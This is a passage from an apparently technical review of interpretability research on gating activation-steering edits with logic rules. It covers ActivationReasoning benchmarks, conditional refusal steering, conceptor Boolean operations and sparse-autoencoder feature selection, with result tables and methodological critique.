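|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, 3 steps | 50.8 | 95.6 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colour words | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
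| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 | 91.0 | 29.8 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

These comparisons are uneven. The language models on their own received each problem's rules as text and had to reason from them. ActivationReasoning received the rules in logical form, and an ordinary program drew the conclusions. Its accuracy hardly changes between one reasoning step and five because such a program doesn't make more mistakes on longer chains. The scores measure whether the system detects the right concepts and whether steering then makes the model give the program's answer.

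Helff and colleagues added a control in which instruction-tuned versions of the models received the same structured rules. The rules did not help much. Llama scored 49.3% on one-step ProntoQA problems and 49.6% on easy ProverQA problems. But the control gave the models only the same information, and they still had to reason without the program. A more informative test would run the program on facts that a language model had extracted from the text, without using any activations.

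Stronger prompting also narrows the gap. When Llama wrote out its reasoning four times and gave the most common answer, it scored 91.3% and 83.7% on the two versions of Rail2Country, compared with 74.7% and 62.7% for ActivationReasoning with the same model. It used about 11 million tokens, while ActivationReasoning used about 2,000. ActivationReasoning still scored higher on PrOntoQA and ProverQA.

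Rail2Country makes it possible to assess the gate and the edit separately. When the text named the colours, the system detected all of them correctly with both models, yet Llama gave the right country in only 74.7% of cases. Most of the loss therefore came after detection. For trains from Egypt and Spain, Llama was right every time without steering but in only 35% of cases with ActivationReasoning.

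The fourth test, BeaverTails, involves no steering. The system classifies questions and answers as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories such as privacy violations and terrorism. Balanced accuracy was 57.9% for the plain SAE, 73.4% for ActivationReasoning with one unit per concept, 79.2% with several units and 83.0% with decision trees. The rules only say that each category implies "unsafe", so together they form one long "or". Nearly all the improvement must therefore come from better readouts and thresholds, which makes the result better evidence for the gate's inputs than for the logic. The decision trees also contain some logic, since a tree can require both slurs and stereotypes while excluding educational uses.

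The readouts are sensitive to the number of units per concept. On PrOntoQA with Gemma, accuracy rose from about 37% with three units to 94% with seven, then fell to 82% with eleven. Whether thresholds were set automatically or by hand made almost no difference.

### Two rules that say less than they seem to

Helff and colleagues illustrate composition with the rule "if Bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge". The conditions also hold for a text about the Bay Bridge, which connects San Francisco with Oakland, or about someone from San Francisco who visits the Brooklyn Bridge. The conclusion is a good guess but doesn't follow from the conditions, so the rule is better treated as a statistical regularity. Boolean forward chaining treats it as certain, so any later rule about the Golden Gate Bridge would use the wrong conclusion. The condition "USA" adds almost no information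 to "San Francisco", but under the product it would lower the value of the conjunction.

More basically, the flag rules do not encode the order of the colours. The printed rule for France is "blue and white and red", and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". "And" is commutative in Boolean logic and under every t-norm, so the two conditions are equivalent. The rules for Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria also coincide. Boolean logic ignores repeated colours, so Austria's "red and white and red" reduces to "red and white". A train in the French colours therefore satisfies the printed conditions for France, the Netherlands, Austria, Argentina and Mongolia.

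The appendix on semantics doesn't resolve this. It defines a proposition as true at a token if the system detects the concept there, and it applies the rules to the propositions that are true at that token. Under that definition, no flag rule would fire, because the three colours appear at different tokens. Combining the evidence from the whole text lets the rules fire but loses the order of the colours.

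Yet with colour words, Gemma got 100% of the French trains and 95% of the Dutch ones right. Presumably, either the program uses the order of the colours in a way the printed rules omit, or the language model, which still receives the description, gets the order from there. Writing the conditions as "the first car is blue, the second is white and the third is red" would make the rules correct under any of the logics.

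### Refusals on chosen topics

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use simpler rules of the form "if the prompt is about this topic, refuse". Their method uses one direction to detect the topic and another to make the model refuse. To find the topic direction, they collect prompts with and without the topic and compute the direction along which the model's internal states differ most between the two sets. They find the refusal direction the same way, using the beginnings of answers that refuse or comply.

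The gate measures how closely the internal state aligns with the condition's direction and compares the result with a threshold. It checks only the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds the refusal direction at several layers while the model generates each token of its answer. A search over layers and thresholds finds the combination with the highest F1 score on training data.

The measure of alignment is the cosine similarity between the internal state and its projection onto the condition's direction, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between the state and the direction. A state that points exactly away from the direction therefore scores as high as one that points along it. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply a tanh function to the projection, but this does not restore the sign.

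Perhaps for this reason, a higher value doesn't always mean more of the concept. In Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt counts as harmful if the value is below 0.048, while in a small Qwen model the value must be above 0.031. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in a third model, Zephyr. Taking the minimum or the product of such raw values would be meaningless because they have no common scale, but each can still be compared with its own threshold, in its own direction.

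Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for three of their seven models.

| | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, with the gate | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
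| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

In Hermes, keeping the edit always on produces refusals for 98% of harmful prompts, so most of the remaining failures occur because the gate does not turn the edit on. In Danube, 23% of harmful prompts get an answer even with constant steering, and a better gate could not fix those failures.

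The low rates for harmless prompts may be optimistic. These prompts are general instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and come from a different collection than the harmful ones. They include few near misses, such as a safe question about drugs. Earlier calculations suggest that near misses could cause most of a rule's false alarms.

A second experiment controls better for this. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same 1,300 ordinary instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping their length and structure similar. Using one condition at a time, they could make Hermes refuse mainly prompts on the chosen topic. They then joined conditions with "or", so that the model refused prompts about hate speech or legal opinions.

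Negation only requires reversing the comparison, so that the gate opens for exactly the prompts that kept it shut before. The rule "if not about health, refuse" turns a general model into one that answers only health questions. Rules of this kind also worked for topics absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted topic was clearly different from the others, as with hate speech, than when it was less distinct, as with legal opinions.

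Conflicts arose when some rules added refusals and others removed them, because a prompt can meet the conditions for both. For Llama 3.1, the published settings add the refusal direction at strength 1.7 in layers 17–24 and subtract it at strength 1 in layers 14–28. If a prompt triggers both edits, the net effect is 0.7 towards refusal in layers 17–24 and 1 away from it in layers 14–16 and 25–28. In logic, two rules with contradictory conclusions indicate an error, but here the edits are added together. An operator can prevent such cases by giving one rule priority, for example by writing "if about health and not about crime, remove the refusal".

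### "And" and "not" for matrices

In the systems above, logic determines whether an edit happens. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply logic to the edits themselves in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. A conceptor is a matrix that preserves some directions of the internal state and weakens others. They fit one for each concept from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences. Directions in which the sentences' internal states have high energy are scaled by a factor near 1, and other directions by a factor near 0. The edit multiplies the internal state by this matrix and may then mix the result with the original state.

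If A and B are the conceptors for two concepts and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, the connectives are

not A = I − A

A and B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

"A or B" is "not (not A and not B)". These formulas look unlike fuzzy logic, but they contain a t-norm. Suppose the two matrices have the same axes, meaning that they weaken the same set of perpendicular directions, possibly by different amounts. Each axis then has one factor in A, call it a, and one in B, call it b. On such an axis, inverting a matrix replaces a by 1/a, so the factor for "A and B" is

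1/(1/a + 1/b − 1) = ab/(a + b − ab)

The last step multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ab. The result is the Hamacher t-norm.

The four conditions are easiest to check if each factor a is rewritten as the odds against it, (1 − a)/a. The formula for "A and B" then adds the odds against a to the odds against b. Addition doesn't depend on order or brackets, higher factors mean lower odds against, and a factor of 1 adds nothing. For factors of 0.7 and 0.6, the odds against are 0.43 and 0.67, which add up to about 1.10. This corresponds to a factor of 1/2.10, or 0.48, which lies between the product, 0.42, and the minimum, 0.6. The matching formula for "A or B", (a + b − 2ab)/(1 − ab), gives 0.79.

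Like the product, this t-norm is not idempotent, since "a and a" is 1/3 when a is 0.5. Ten factors of 0.9 combine to 0.47, compared with 0.35 under the product. However, the numbers here are factors that weaken directions, so 0.48 does not measure how far a message is about both concepts. Conceptors fitted to real data also rarely share exactly the same axes, and when the axes differ, the matrix formula does not work one factor at a time.

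"And not" should work better than "and" for concepts with little overlap. Suppose A has factors of 0.9 and 0.1 on two axes, and B has 0.1 and 0.9, so each concept mainly uses its own axis. "A and B" then has a factor of about 0.10 on both axes, which suppresses nearly everything. "A and not B" has factors of 0.82 and 0.05, which leaves A's main axis almost intact.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on the small model Gemma 2 2B with 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one option that matched both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one that was neutral. They measured the average probability the model gave each type of option. The overlap was about 0.19 for politics and sentiment and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights, on a scale where 1 means identical.

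| Operation | Option | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment and not politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion and not LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Abortion and not LGBTQ rights | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Combining conceptors with "and" had small effects for both pairs of concepts. For politics and sentiment, the average probability of the "both" option rose, but the model did not choose it more often. "And not" had larger effects. The conceptor for sentiment alone raised "sentiment only" by 0.01, while adding "and not politics" raised it by 0.06. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, "and not" moved probability away from the unwanted concept and towards the wanted one.

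Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that "and" needs overlapping concepts. The geometry supports this, but the measured gains hardly do. The gain was 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and 0.05 for the pair with more. Two pairs are also too few to separate the effect of overlap from other differences, and the figures come from the best settings found for each method. The test did not compare the Hamacher "and" with another definition, such as one based on the minimum, so it provides no evidence for this t-norm in particular.

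The experiments on single concepts give some support to using conceptors for edits. The ordinary method of adding a direction produced repetitive or incoherent text in 58% of settings when the direction was a concept's average state, and in 30% when the average state for random sentences was subtracted first. Mixing the conceptor's output with the original state did so in 13% of settings, and replacing the state completely did so in 38%. A fuzzy gate could naturally set the mixing proportion, but complete replacement usually steered more strongly, so such a gate would again give up some steering strength to reduce the risk of repetitive or incoherent text.

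### Features that predict and features that change

A gate needs features whose activations predict whether a condition holds, while an edit needs features that alter the model's behaviour when changed. Researchers often use the same SAE units for both, ranking them by how closely their activations vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) showed in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such a ranking can be a poor way to choose features for edits.

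In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the SAE unit with the highest score barely changes this probability. Switching off the unit ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this changes the model's internal state only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after the fact to illustrate the contrast, but they prove that the problem is general.

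A simplified case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose an internal state has two entries, x and y, that are equal on every natural prompt. The model's output could be x, y or 2y − x, and all three give the same result on every natural prompt. If an edit raises x by 1 and leaves y alone, the output rises by 1, stays the same or falls by 1, depending on the formula. No amount of data from natural prompts can therefore determine the size or even the sign of an edit's effect, because the edit makes x and y differ and natural prompts never do.

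The gap can also appear when natural prompts do vary in the right direction. A probe's output may rise with other properties of the prompt that an edit to one unit does not change. The model's response may be curved, so that the average slope across prompts differs from the slope at the current state. Finally, when researchers switch a unit off, the size of the edit varies between prompts and may be largest where the model is least sensitive.

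An operator with access to the network can calculate the effect of a small edit from the gradient, which gives the change in output for a tiny change in each entry of the internal state. This takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared gradients and probes across four combinations of language model and SAE. When switching off a single unit had some effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The probes probably scored below 50% partly because they read only the last token and predict no change for units inactive there.

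An implication between concept readouts may not hold after an edit to the activations. "Names a drug" may predict "medicine" in 95% of messages, but raising the first readout will raise the second only if the network computes one from the other or if their directions overlap. Lowering "asks for a dose" from 0.6 to 0.2 doesn't change what the user asked, and the network may still have the information elsewhere in its state.

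The steering rule's gate can keep using the readouts for "medicine" and "asks for a dose" if they predict well on new messages. The direction for caution needs a separate test that compares the model's answers with and without the edit. Gradients can narrow the candidates, but they describe only small changes. The final test should use the full steering strength, since raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 on PrOntoQA cut the share of correct answers from 94% to 34%.
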